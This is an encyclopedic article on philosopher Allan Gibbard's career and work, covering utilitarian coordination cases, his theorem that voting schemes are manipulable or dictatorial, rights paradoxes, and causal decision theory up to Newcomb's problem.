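# Allan Gibbard's career and his work on voting, decision and ethics

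## Education, teaching posts, honors and collaborators

Allan Gibbard (born April 7, 1942) is an American philosopher who works mainly on ethics. He taught at the University of Michigan from 1977 and is now emeritus. In 1973 he published a proof that every voting scheme with at least three possible outcomes either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport preferences. In 1978 he and William Harper published one of the founding papers of causal decision theory, the view that one should judge an act by what it would bring about. In a series of books beginning in 1990, he developed the view that thinking one ought to do something is much like having a plan to do it.

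Gibbard's voting proof belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision. His books are about normative questions, such as whether to smoke, which concern what one ought to do, believe or feel rather than what is the case.

Gibbard's earliest work was on utilitarianism, the view that what is right depends on how much good results for everyone. Direct (or act) utilitarians apply that test to each act. Indirect (or rule) utilitarians apply it to something people share, such as a rule or a moral code, and then judge acts by the code that passes. If a promise has become inconvenient, a direct utilitarian weighs the good and bad effects of breaking it. An indirect utilitarian works out which code about promises would do the most good if a whole society adopted it, and follows that code even when breaking it would do slightly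 more good.

### From Swarthmore to Michigan

Gibbard grew up in West Virginia, where his father was a professor of sociology. He entered Swarthmore College in 1959 intending to study mathematics and physics. He told Richard Marshall in an interview for *3:AM* that he had thought philosophy was mostly bad arguments for the existence of God. He took the introductory course only because his parents thought he might like it. His teacher, Jerome Shaffer, drew the front rows into arguments that Gibbard found gripping. In a later course on the philosophy of science, he sat with David Lewis, who became one of the most influential philosophers of his generation, and they "in effect taught the course from our seats".

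Gibbard kept mathematics as his major, with minors in physics and philosophy. Richard Brandt's seminar on moral philosophy, which he took in his senior year, settled his career. Halfway through it he told Brandt that he would go on in philosophy, and a week or two later he told him that he would join the Peace Corps first.

He taught mathematics and physics at Achimota School in Ghana from 1963 to 1965. The fullest account of those years is in Adler and Weymark (2021), *Allan Gibbard*, a Springer book chapter that prints an interview he gave in October 2015 to Matthew Adler, a law professor, and John Weymark, an economist. Among the academics he grew up with, Gibbard said, the highest value was a free and enquiring mind. In Ghana the adults he met seemed to want their children to behave well and obey. (He added that one can find the same attitude in America, and that he had known only a small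 slice of the country.)

Gibbard used the contrast in a paper he wrote at Harvard for John Rawls, who was then finishing *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls derived principles of justice from the Original Position, an imagined choice in which people settle the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. He assumed they would greatly value the freedom to form and revise their own plans of life. Gibbard objected that many real people do not have the goals Rawls gave his choosers.

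Gibbard's curriculum vitae, *Allan F. Gibbard* (2013), lists his time at Harvard as 1965–69 and his doctorate as 1971. In one of his questions, Weymark dates the start of graduate school to 1969, but by then Gibbard was leaving for his first job. Rawls supervised the thesis lightly. He had little interest in its subject, and by Gibbard's account his advice was essentially that it was very good and in places a little obscure. Rawls's lectures influenced Gibbard more, especially the claim that people respond more strongly to fair reciprocity than to pure altruism. W. V. Quine, the dominant figure in the department, was another large influence, though Gibbard did not come to share all of his views. In 1968–69 Gibbard talked his way into a seminar that Rawls taught with the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, which eventually led to the voting theorem.

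He taught at the University of Chicago from 1969 to 1974 and at the University of Pittsburgh from 1974 to 1977, when the University of Michigan hired him as a full professor. Brandt had moved there from Swarthmore long before, as had Lawrence Sklar and Jaegwon Kim, who had been young assistant professors at Swarthmore when Gibbard was there. For about two decades Gibbard had lunch once or twice a week with Brandt and the moral philosopher William Frankena, and they often argued about what a person's good consists in.

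Gibbard taught his last class in the winter term of 2015. He lists his retirement date as January 2016 on his web page, *Allan Gibbard*, while the University of Michigan department newsletter (2016) gives the end of 2015, which is effectively the same date. He remains on the university's *Emeritus Faculty* list.

### "What if everyone did the same?"

Gibbard's first publication grew out of an essay he wrote for the seminar. Brandt had put one of his own papers on reserve for that week, but Gibbard forgot to read it before writing the essay. In the paper, Brandt argued that a fairly straightforward form of rule utilitarianism is "extensionally equivalent" to act utilitarianism, meaning that the two require exactly the same acts. Gibbard had already concluded that they are not equivalent.

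A familiar argument that act and rule utilitarianism are equivalent starts with a rule against breaking promises. If an exception for some kind of case would do more good, the better rule includes that exception. Once every helpful exception has been added, the rule becomes "do whatever does the most good", which is act utilitarianism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* still includes this "collapse" among its arguments against rule utilitarianism.

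A case with two people shows where the argument fails. A river is rising. Closing the upper floodgate would save ten houses and closing the lower one would save six, but each gate takes two people to close. Ann and Ben set out from opposite banks and cannot reach each other.

| Houses saved | Ben goes to the upper gate | Ben goes to the lower gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the upper gate | 10 | 0 |
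| Ann goes to the lower gate | 0 | 6 |

Suppose Ann and Ben are both heading for the lower gate. Given what Ben is doing, Ann will save six houses if she carries on and none if she turns back, so on act utilitarianism she ought to carry on. The same holds for Ben. Each does the best thing open to them, but together they lose four houses they could have saved. Now suppose Ann asks what would happen if everyone did the same. Ten houses would be saved if everyone went to the upper gate and six if everyone went to the lower gate, so by this test she ought to go to the upper gate. The two theories give opposite verdicts in the same circumstances, so they are not equivalent.

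Adding exceptions does not remove the difference. Two people can both perfectly follow the rule "do whatever does the most good, given what the other does" and still meet at the lower gate, whereas they would save ten houses every time if they both followed the rule "go to the upper gate".

The case is awkward for rule utilitarians too. If Ben goes to the lower gate regardless, Ann saves nobody's house by following the better rule. Smart (1956), a defender of act utilitarianism, would have thought she was wrong to follow it. He wrote that one must break a rule if doing so does more good in total, whatever would happen if everybody broke it.

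Donald Regan, later Gibbard's colleague at Michigan, based his book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) on the conflict. He distinguished two questions that earlier writers had conflated: whether universal success in following act utilitarianism guarantees the best result for the group, and whether it is compatible with that result. In the floodgates case, Ann and Ben satisfy the theory by meeting at either gate, so it allows the best result, meeting at the upper gate, but doesn't guarantee it. Regan proposed that each person should first find out who else is willing and able to co-operate, and then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. Ann would go to the upper gate if Ben is a co-operator and to the lower gate if he is not.

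Brandt told Gibbard, his student, that the essay ought to be publishable if it was true, but then said it was not ready yet. Several drafts later, Gibbard received a letter in Ghana with another student's paper about his own. He thought both the student and Brandt were muddled about the matter, and decided to write as if he were explaining it to his younger sister at age twelve. The *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted that version before he got to graduate school and published it in 1965 as "Rule-Utilitarianism: Merely an Illusory Alternative?"

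### Could act utilitarians keep an agreement?

Gibbard returned to the subject for his dissertation, *Utilitarianism and Coordination*, partly because he had no better one. A summer's work on ethical relativism had produced little, and a fifth year at Harvard would have meant teaching a large survey course. He developed the argument about rules and added a reply to D. H. Hodgson, an Australian judge.

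In 1967 Hodgson argued that ideally rational act utilitarians who each know the others are the same could not make and keep agreements. Adrian Piper explains the circularity in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*. Ann will keep an agreement with Ben only if keeping it does the most good, which is very often true only if Ben is counting on her. But Ben knows how she reasons, so he will count on her only if he already has grounds to think she will keep it, and neither has a starting point for their reasoning.

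Suppose this time that the two floodgates are equally good, each saving ten houses, and that Ann and Ben agreed the day before on the upper one. Let *p* be the probability Ann assigns to Ben going there. She can expect to save 10*p* houses at the upper gate and 10(1 − *p*) at the lower, so the upper gate is better whenever *p* is above one half. The same is true for Ben. If each thinks the other is more likely than not to keep the agreement, each does the most good by keeping it, and neither needs a separate moral rule about promises. Game theorists call such a pattern, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, a Nash equilibrium. Gibbard did not think he had heard the term at the time, although Lewis was then using game theory in his book on convention.

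Gibbard answered by asking which agreements act utilitarians would keep if they could establish the expectation that they would keep them. Hodgson's defenders will say that Gibbard concedes the point with that "if", because the puzzle was how the expectation could ever arise. Piper, who sides with Hodgson, concludes that the idea of a society of known, ideal act utilitarians is incoherent.

The answer seems good enough for people with any history of doing what they say, since they need only a small tilt in *p*. It is less secure for an imagined society that starts with no such history. It also doesn't help with a secret promise to someone who has since died, where no living person's expectations are at stake. Gibbard returned to the subject in "Act-Utilitarian Agreements" (1978).

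His later position draws in part on both of his teachers. He told Adler and Weymark that, like the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, he thinks direct utilitarian calculation would suit archangels but would make a poor ethos for a human society. In his view, we should look for the ethos that would have the best results.

Gibbard also thinks that Rawls was in effect an indirect utilitarian, though most readers take him to be utilitarianism's great opponent. Rawls argued that people in the Original Position would choose to give the worst-off the best prospects possible, because they would care little about gains beyond what that principle secures and would abhor what the alternatives might bring. Gibbard points out that, given those premises, anyone trying to maximize expected good would choose the same principle. He reads Rawls as rejecting only the direct form of utilitarianism, and thinks Brandt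 and Rawls were defending one sort of view, "Brandt perhaps more straightforwardly and Rawls perhaps more convincingly". He does worry that utilitarianism may not do enough for reciprocity, since it can require a person to give full weight to the good of people who give none in return.

### The statue and the lump of clay

"Contingent Identity" (1975) is unlike the rest of Gibbard's work. In it, he argued that a statue and the lump of clay it is made of can be identical even though they might not have been. In his example, a sculptor models the top and bottom halves of a figure in separate pieces of clay, then presses them together, creating the statue and a new lump at the same moment. Later someone smashes the figure to bits, and both cease to exist. Because the two share all their matter and their entire history, Gibbard concluded that the statue is the lump. Yet the sculptor could have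 squeezed the wet clay into a ball, in which case the lump would have survived and the statue would not.

Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, hold that identity is never accidental, and infer that the statue and the lump are two objects in the same place. Gibbard avoided the inference by arguing that whether "could survive squeezing" is true of a thing depends on how one refers to it. It is true of this thing considered as a lump and false of it considered as a statue. His view requires giving up the natural thought that what could happen to an object is a fact about the object alone. Three anthologies reprinted the paper, including one edited by Ernest Sosa and Kim, Gibbard's former logic teacher.

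### Honors and joint work

The Econometric Society elected Gibbard a fellow in 1984, as did the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 1990. Michigan gave him a chair named for Brandt in 1992 and raised it to a distinguished university professorship in 1994. He was president of the American Philosophical Association's Central Division in 2001–02. The American Philosophical Society, a separate learned body, elected him in 2005, and the National Academy of Sciences did so in 2009. The National Academy's member page, *Allan Gibbard*, lists economic sciences as his primary section and social and political sciences as his secondary one. This is unusual for a moral philosopher and is probably due to his voting theorem. In retirement he gave the *2022 Central Division Dewey Lecture*, titled "The Question Is How to Live".

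Gibbard also wrote with economists. When the American Philosophical Association asked him for a paper on the philosophy of economics, he doubted that he knew the subject well enough and recruited Hal Varian. In "Economic Models" (1978), they addressed philosophers who thought economists foolish for reasoning from plainly false assumptions. They argued that a model can help to explain a real situation if its assumptions are close enough to the truth. A model can also help as a caricature that exaggerates a few important features, provided that its conclusions still hold when one draws the caricature differently. Gibbard wrote "Arrow's Theorem with a Fixed Feasible Alternative" (1987), on Arrow's impossibility result about combining individual rankings into a group ranking, with Aanund Hylland and Weymark, who later interviewed him.

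Gibbard's main collaborators in ethics were two Michigan colleagues, Stephen Darwall and Peter Railton. The three wrote "Toward Fin de Siècle Ethics" (1992), a survey of about 75 pages for the hundredth anniversary of the *Philosophical Review*, and edited the anthology *Moral Discourse and Practice* (1997). Railton came to Michigan two years after Gibbard and stayed until May 2025, according to the University of Michigan's *Report of Faculty Retirement* (2025). Gibbard wrote on decision theory with Harper and, twenty years later, with James Joyce.

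Michigan marked his retirement in May 2016 with a conference called "Gibbardfest". Three of the conference papers appear in *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* (2022), a free online volume on his work. Its editors, Billy Dunaway and David Plunkett, both worked with him as doctoral students and first thought of the book in 2014. The twenty-one essays range from Harper's on decision theory to Silk's *Weak and strong necessity modals* (2022), on the difference between "ought" and "must". Gibbard wrote a reply to the contributors.

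## Why every serious voting scheme can be manipulated

### The seminar and Arrow's theorem

Gibbard found Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* in the Harvard philosophy department's library, and it amazed and puzzled him, so he was eager to join the 1968–69 seminar with Arrow, Rawls and Sen. Rawls said it was only for economics graduate students, but Gibbard insisted on joining. He told Adler and Weymark that he barely spoke until it was his turn to present a paper.

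What puzzled him was Arrow's theorem. Suppose one voter ranks three options in the order x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so majority voting goes round in a circle. The options could be candidates, policies or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* notes, distributions of income. Arrow asked whether some other method could always turn individual rankings into a sensible group ranking. He proved that with at least two voters and three options, no method meets all four of these conditions:

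- It gives a group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the group ranking is transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z).
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y. This is the Pareto principle.
- The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
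- Nobody is a dictator, a person whose every preference becomes the group's.

Sen spent one session of the seminar recommending a weaker first condition, "quasi-transitivity", under which the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be. Some methods meet the relaxed conditions. For instance, a group could rank x above y only when everyone prefers x, and treat all other pairs as ties. If Ann's order is x, y, z and Ben's is y, z, x, then x ties with both y and z even though y ranks above z. But this method lets any one person prevent the group from ranking anything above anything else.

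In his term paper, Gibbard proved that every method meeting the relaxed conditions creates an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way whenever they all agree and can each veto any group preference contrary to their own. If the oligarchy has only one member, that person is Arrow's dictator, and if it includes everyone, the group can hardly decide anything. Gibbard, who had read a lot of Polish history, called this a "liberum veto oligarchy" after the rule that let a single deputy block the Polish parliament.

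The paper won a Harvard prize, but Gibbard did not publish it because he knew of no published work for it to respond to. He rewrote the theorem around 1970 as a reply to an article by the philosopher Frederic Schick. Then others published proofs of the same result, and he never submitted his. The seminar paper appeared in 2014, with an introduction by Weymark (2014).

Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, blamed Arrow's result mainly on two requirements. "Independence" requires that a group's choice not depend on anyone's preferences about unavailable options. "Fixity" requires that a single group ranking settle every choice, whatever options are available. Gibbard argued that Arrow's case for independence undermines any reason for fixity. If only preferences about available options count, then making another option z available means that preferences about z count too,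 and the group may reasonably change its mind about x and y.

Gibbard also had doubts about independence. He thought that the strength of a preference bears on its moral weight, so preferences about unavailable options can be relevant because they can show that strength. For example, Patrick Henry's "Give me liberty or give me death" indicates a strong preference for liberty, even if nobody is proposing to kill him.

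### From a class preparation to a theorem

During the seminar, Arrow remarked that independence was equivalent to strategy-proofness. A voting scheme is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. The next year, Gibbard decided to include the point in a class he was preparing at Chicago for two registered students and two auditors. He assumed it would take five minutes to work out, but he was stuck for several weeks. The main idea came to him one afternoon at a card table in Urbana, where he was visiting his fiancée.

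Before Gibbard, William Vickrey had made a related conjecture in 1960, and Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote in 1961 that a voting procedure immune to strategic voting seemed unlikely to exist. But Barbera, Berga and Moreno (2017) date the start of thorough work on the subject to Gibbard's paper and one by the economist Mark Satterthwaite.

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), Gibbard considered schemes that select exactly one winner for every combination of reported rankings, without using chance. He proved that any such scheme with at least three possible outcomes either can be manipulated by a single voter or has a dictator, someone who is guaranteed their favorite among the possible outcomes. Options on the ballot that can never win don't count toward the three. A majority vote between two options has no dictator and can't be manipulated by a single voter.

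The Borda count shows what manipulation looks like. With four options, each ballot gives three points to its first choice, two to its second, one to its third and none to its last. Two voters rank the options x, y, z, w. The third voter's true ranking is y, x, z, w, but this voter considers reporting y, z, w, x.

| Option | Points from the first two voters | Total if the third voter is honest | Total if the third voter misreports |
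|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| y | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| z | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| w | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third voter gets their second choice, x, by voting honestly and their first choice, y, by casting the false ballot. Procaccia (2021) teaches the same example with different letters in *Strategic Manipulation*. The false ballot can backfire. If the first two voters anticipate it and report x, z, w, y to keep y from winning, then x and z tie on six points each, although no voter truly ranks z higher than third.

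### Game forms

Gibbard first proved the theorem for voters who report rankings, but many real ballots do not use rankings. Under approval voting, each voter ticks as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most ticks wins. Someone who prefers x to y and y to z should tick y as well as x if the real race is between y and z, but not if it is between x and y. Both ballots are honest, but the voter has to guess how other people will vote to choose between them.

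At Cambridge, in what he thought was the summer of 1970, Gibbard found a version of the theorem that covers such cases. A game form is a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of the players' strategies, without specifying the players' preferences. A strategy is dominant for a player if it gives that player an outcome at least as good as any other strategy would, whatever the others do. Gibbard called a game form "straightforward" if every player has a dominant strategy however they rank the outcomes. He proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, a player who can secure any possible outcome whatever the others do.

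The result about voting follows directly. If no voter could ever gain by misreporting their ranking, honesty would be a dominant strategy whatever that ranking was, so the scheme would be straightforward. A straightforward scheme with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

### The proof

Gibbard proved the theorem by turning any straightforward game form into a method of group ranking and then applying Arrow's theorem. The steps are easier to follow if nobody is indifferent between outcomes. (Gibbard allowed for indifference and used a fixed order to break ties.)

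Take a straightforward game form *g* with at least three possible outcomes. For each player *i* and each ranking P, choose a dominant strategy σᵢ(P). Now imagine that the players hand their rankings to a clerk, who plays the chosen strategies for them. This makes a voting scheme:

v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ))

Nobody can gain by giving the clerk a false ranking, because the clerk already plays a best strategy for the true one.

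It follows that if one voter changes their list and the winner changes from a to b, the voter must have moved b from below a to above it. If the old list had b above a, a person with those preferences would have gained by submitting the new list. If the new list had a above b, a person with those preferences would have gained by submitting the old one.

The next step is to build a group ranking. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of everyone's list, keep each person's order between the two, and put all the other outcomes below them in one fixed order. The group ranks x above y if x wins with these altered lists, and y above x if y wins.

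No third outcome can win. Since x is a possible outcome, it wins with some set of lists, and it still wins as each person in turn moves it to the top of their list. So x wins when everyone puts x first and y second. If the people who prefer y then swap the two, one person at a time, each swap raises only y, so the winner can only be x or y.

The group ranking meets Arrow's first three conditions:

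- If everyone prefers x to y, then x heads every altered list and wins, as the Pareto principle requires.
- The altered lists differ only in how people order x and y, so the comparison is independent of everything else.
- The ranking is transitive. Suppose it went in a circle, with x above y, y above z and z above x. Move all three to the top of every list. One of them must win, and the argument is the same whichever it is, so let it be x. Now move y down to its place among the other outcomes, one list at a time. Nobody has raised anything above x, so x still wins. But these are the lists for comparing x with z, and z was supposed to beat x.

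By Arrow's theorem, the group ranking must have a dictator. Suppose the dictator's favorite is x but some other outcome y wins under *v*. Moving x and y to the top of everyone's list puts nothing above y that was not already above it, so y still wins. Then the group ranks y above x, which is impossible because the dictator prefers x. So the dictator always gets their favorite under *v*.

The same person is also a dictator in *g*. Suppose the dictator plays the chosen strategy for a ranking headed by x, but the others play strategies that produce a different outcome, y. If each of the others then switches to the chosen strategy for a ranking headed by y, the outcome is still y, because those strategies are dominant. The previous step ruled that out.

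### A rejection and a second proof

Gibbard sent the paper to a new journal, *Theory and Decision*, with a note saying that the result might be trivial but he could not see that it was. One editor replied that it was trivial because, by Arrow's theorem, any method is imposed or dictatorial. The editor wrote that any method is therefore also imposed, dictatorial or manipulable, just as it is "imposed, dictatorial, or a hot dog". The other editor made the same argument in two pages.

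The Borda count shows the mistake. It has no dictator, and any option can win if enough voters favor it. Arrow's theorem does not rule it out because the Borda count violates independence, a condition the editors had left out. Gibbard had to prove that strategy-proofness implies independence. He sent the paper to *Econometrica* and later gathered that Arrow and Sen had refereed it.

Satterthwaite had independently proved a version of the theorem in his doctoral thesis, and economists now call it the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. His direct proof did not rely on Arrow's theorem. His 1975 article also showed that the two theorems can be derived from each other, an idea he credited to reading Gibbard's paper. Gibbard admired the direct proof and the connections Satterthwaite drew from it.

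### Schemes that use chance

The 1973 theorem does not cover schemes that use chance. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), Gibbard studied schemes in which ranked ballots determine each option's probability of winning. He called such a scheme strategy-proof only if voters could never raise their expected utility by misreporting their preferences. A voter's expected utility is the average value they place on the outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability.

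Some schemes are strategy-proof. One is to draw a single ballot from a hat and adopt its first choice. Another is to draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. A third is to toss a coin to decide which of those methods to use. Gibbard called all three unattractive, and proved that every strategy-proof scheme is, like them, a probability mixture of schemes in which only one voter's ballot counts and schemes in which only two fixed options can win.

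A vote between two randomly drawn options can easily exclude the best one. With three options, a favorite shared by every voter is left out a third of the time. Gibbard showed that with at least three options, the only strategy-proof scheme that never chooses an option everyone ranks below the same alternative is one that picks a voter at random to be dictator.

Random dictatorship has a different fault, which is that it can select a lottery when everyone would prefer another outcome. Suppose Ann values x at 10, y at 9 and z at 0, while Ben values z at 10, y at 9 and x at 0. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each an expected value of 5. Both would prefer to get y for certain, which each values at 9. Gibbard proved that if a strategy-proof scheme never selects a lottery when everyone would prefer another, it must have an outright dictator.

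Gibbard told Adler and Weymark that one should "tolerate some manipulability" rather than adopt the defective schemes that prevent it, although he thought a lottery could be a reasonable way to break a tie. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh view drawing a ballot or a pair of options at random a little more favorably, calling it perhaps not entirely unreasonable. But they agree that in many settings neither method would be acceptable.

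Tolerating manipulation also has drawbacks. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a widely liked candidate can lose because voters expect the candidate to lose and don't want to waste their votes. Nobody then learns how popular the candidate was. Well-informed voters can also use their ballots more effectively than others. These are good reasons to discourage manipulation, but they hardly justify letting one voter dictate the outcome.

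### How far the theorem reaches

A scheme is manipulable if one voter could gain by misreporting their preferences in at least one possible situation. The theorem does not show how often such situations arise or whether voters would recognize them. It also assumes that voters may hold any preferences.

Without that last assumption, the result can fail. Suppose five committee members must set a tax rate, and their ideal rates are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Each likes a rate less the further it is above or below their ideal. Economists call such preferences "single-peaked". If the committee adopts the median of the reported ideals, the rate is 30. The member who wants 40 cannot raise it by reporting 90, because the median stays at 30, and can only lower it by reporting less than 30. By the same reasoning, no other member can gain by misreporting, and the rule has no dictator.

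The escape works only where people really have single-peaked preferences. Conitzer and Walsh note that if the committee rejected every ballot that was not single-peaked, it would force some members to misreport. A committee setting two taxes can take the median for each, but members may have reason to misreport if their ideal level for one tax depends on the level of the other.

Another hope, proposed by John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick in 1989, is that manipulation may be too hard to work out. They imagined a manipulator who knows everyone else's ballot and wants a particular option to win. For the Borda count, the problem is easy. The manipulator puts that option first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without beating the first. In the earlier example, the third voter puts y first and can safely put z second and w third. That leaves x last, as in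 the false ballot in the table.

Finding a successful manipulation is harder under the single transferable vote, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to their next choices, and repeats until one option remains. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

The computational difficulty of manipulation is guaranteed only in the worst cases. With four options there are 24 possible rankings, and a manipulator who knows the other ballots can try them all. The computer scientist Nisarg Shah points out that, for many voting rules, a fast method finds a manipulation for almost all combinations of ballots where one exists. In practice, not knowing how others will vote is probably a greater obstacle than the computation.

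### Rights and the color of a wall

Gibbard's term paper also contained an example about marriage, which he developed in "A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim" (1974). Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who wants whatever she wants. Edwin would most like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge.

Edwin has a right not to marry, so everyone staying single should rank above Edwin marrying Angelina. Angelina and the judge have a right to marry each other, so their marriage should rank above everyone staying single. But all three prefer Angelina marrying Edwin to her marrying the judge, so by the Pareto principle her marriage to Edwin should rank higher, which makes the ranking circular.

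Sen had proved a general theorem of this kind, published in 1970, though Gibbard believed he had not known of it when he presented his own. Sen showed that the Pareto principle conflicts with even a very modest assignment of rights, in which two people each have the final say over one pair of options. He took this as a reason to doubt the Pareto principle.

Gibbard replied that the natural idea of rights leads to contradiction even without the Pareto principle. Suppose two neighbors, a man and a woman, each have the final say over whether to paint their own wall white or yellow. He wants his wall to match hers, and she wants hers to differ from his.

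| His wall | Her wall | Who objects | What they would choose instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | She does | White and yellow |
| White | Yellow | He does | Yellow and yellow |
| Yellow | Yellow | She does | Yellow and white |
| Yellow | White | He does | White and white |

Every outcome violates somebody's right, and the objections form a cycle. Gibbard concluded that Sen's argument could not discredit the Pareto principle. The modest rights in Sen's argument are consistent by themselves, but the reason for believing in them seems to be the broader principle that people should decide their own affairs. That principle already fails in the case of the walls. In 2015 Gibbard said he was as puzzled as ever by Sen's view.

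One remedy is to make rights weaker. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, quotes Gibbard's comparison of his weaker principle with Sen's. Sen gave each person a strong say over one pair of options, while Gibbard gave each person a say over many pairs, but only when their preference about their own affairs is unconditional. Neither neighbor prefers one color unconditionally, so the circle disappears. The weaker principle can still conflict with the Pareto principle, so Gibbard also proposed that people can waive their rights. Edwin would waive his right to stay single, because insisting on it would lead to Angelina marrying the judge, and he would rather marry her himself.

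Sen preferred to limit the Pareto principle. Suzumura explains that Sen's solution relies on at least one person being a "liberal", who asks that their preferences count only where they fit with what other people want in those people's own protected affairs. If Edwin is a liberal, his wish to keep Angelina from the judge does not count, and she marries the judge. On Gibbard's solution, she marries Edwin. All three people prefer Gibbard's result, which is a strong point in its favor. One can object that whom Angelina marries, if not Edwin, is none of Edwin's business.

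Robert Nozick objected to the way both of them modeled rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a right does not rank outcomes. People exercise their rights by fixing certain features of the world, and a group choice applies only to whatever is left open. The neighbors each paint their own wall, and although one of them will wish they had chosen differently, nobody's right has been violated. Suzumura traces a series of later game-theoretic accounts of rights to this observation.

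Nozick's model seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by a right to paint their own wall, which is a right to choose the color without any guarantee that they will like the combination. Gibbard did not think he had to choose between the two. He told Adler and Weymark that one can still ask which courses of events are morally acceptable given people's preferences, and that social choice theory suits that question.

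## Causal decision theory: the 1978 paper with William Harper

### Lewis, Stalnaker and the smoking gene

Gibbard took up decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when unsure what will happen, after he had begun working on voting. When the philosopher Patrick Suppes told him over lunch at Stanford in 1972, "You do decision theory", Gibbard had to ask what it was. He learned it from William Harper, who taught at the University of Western Ontario from 1970 to 2010. According to the Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *William L. Harper*, Harper wrote his dissertation on rational belief and counterfactuals, which are propositions of the form "if I were to do A, then B would happen".

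In *Meaning, Decision, and Norms*, Gibbard recalls a spaghetti dinner in Pittsburgh shortly before Christmas 1973. At the end, the host, Richmond Thomason, brought out a toy blackboard and told Harper to give a talk. Harper described an exchange he had witnessed between David Lewis and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Stalnaker had proposed that the probability of "if A, then B" is always the conditional probability of B given A, meaning how likely B is if A is supposed true. Lewis had proved that this holds only in trivial cases.

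A fair die shows the problem. The probability of a six given an even roll is 1/3, so on Stalnaker's proposal "if it's even, it's a six" has a probability of 1/3. The proposal should still hold after one learns more. Learning that the number is a six raises the conditional's probability to 1, and learning that it isn't lowers it to 0. The chance of a six is 1/6, so the conditional's probability beforehand must be 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0, which is 1/6, not 1/3.

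Stalnaker replied that the two probabilities can differ, and that the difference matters for decisions. His example came from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer and that a gene might cause both. Fisher was wrong, but the example only requires that he could have been right. If he were, learning that one was about to smoke would be bad news, because it would indicate the gene, but smoking itself would do no harm. The counterfactual "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer" would be no more probable than "if I were to abstain, I would get cancer". Stalnaker proposed that people should decide by the probabilities of such counterfactuals. In this example, someone who enjoyed smoking would then have no reason to give it up.

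Gibbard and Harper began their paper in 1975, while Gibbard was staying at Harper's house for a conference. Harper had raised Lewis's proof and Stalnaker's reply after a talk by Richard Jeffrey, a leading decision theorist, and a participant offered to add a session on them. Harper told Gibbard about it that evening, and after a long discussion they had a draft. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* circulated as a discussion paper in January 1976 (Gibbard and Harper 1976) and appeared in the conference volume in 1978.

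Harper says that Gibbard deserves far more of the credit for the paper than Harper does, while Gibbard says it was very much joint work. Gibbard told Adler and Weymark that he and Harper were mostly developing Stalnaker's idea, and that "we buried this acknowledgment too far in the footnotes". Stalnaker had set out the idea in a letter to Lewis, but the letter was still unpublished when the paper appeared, so most readers first learned of the idea from the paper.

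### Two kinds of expected utility

An act's expected utility weights the value of each possible outcome by a probability, and Gibbard and Harper distinguished two ways of choosing the weights. Write D(O) for how desirable an outcome O is, and A □→ O for "if I were to do A, then O would happen". Then:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × D(O)

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × D(O)

V, which Jeffrey had used, measures how welcome it would be to learn that one had done the act. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the highest V. U measures how much good one can expect the act to bring about, and causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the highest U.

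U and V usually agree. If one actually does A, then "if I were to do A, O would happen" is true exactly when O happens. So, given A, the counterfactual and the outcome have the same probability:

P(A □→ O | A) = P(O | A)

If doing A is no evidence about whether the counterfactual is true, then P(A □→ O) equals the left-hand side, so U and V use the same weights. Taking an umbrella, for example, is normally no evidence about whether an umbrella would keep one dry. But in Fisher's story, smoking is evidence that one has the gene and would therefore get cancer whatever one did, so U and V differ.

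### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick published in 1969. Ann can take only a closed box, or take it and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both.

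| | The million is there | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Ann takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Ann takes one box, there is a 90 percent chance that the predictor foresaw it, so V is 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. If she takes both, V is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000, or $101,000. V is higher for taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

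Let *m* be the probability Ann assigns to the million already being there. Her choice cannot change what is in the box, so U is $1,000,000*m* for taking one box and $1,000,000*m* + $1,000 for taking both. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *m* is.

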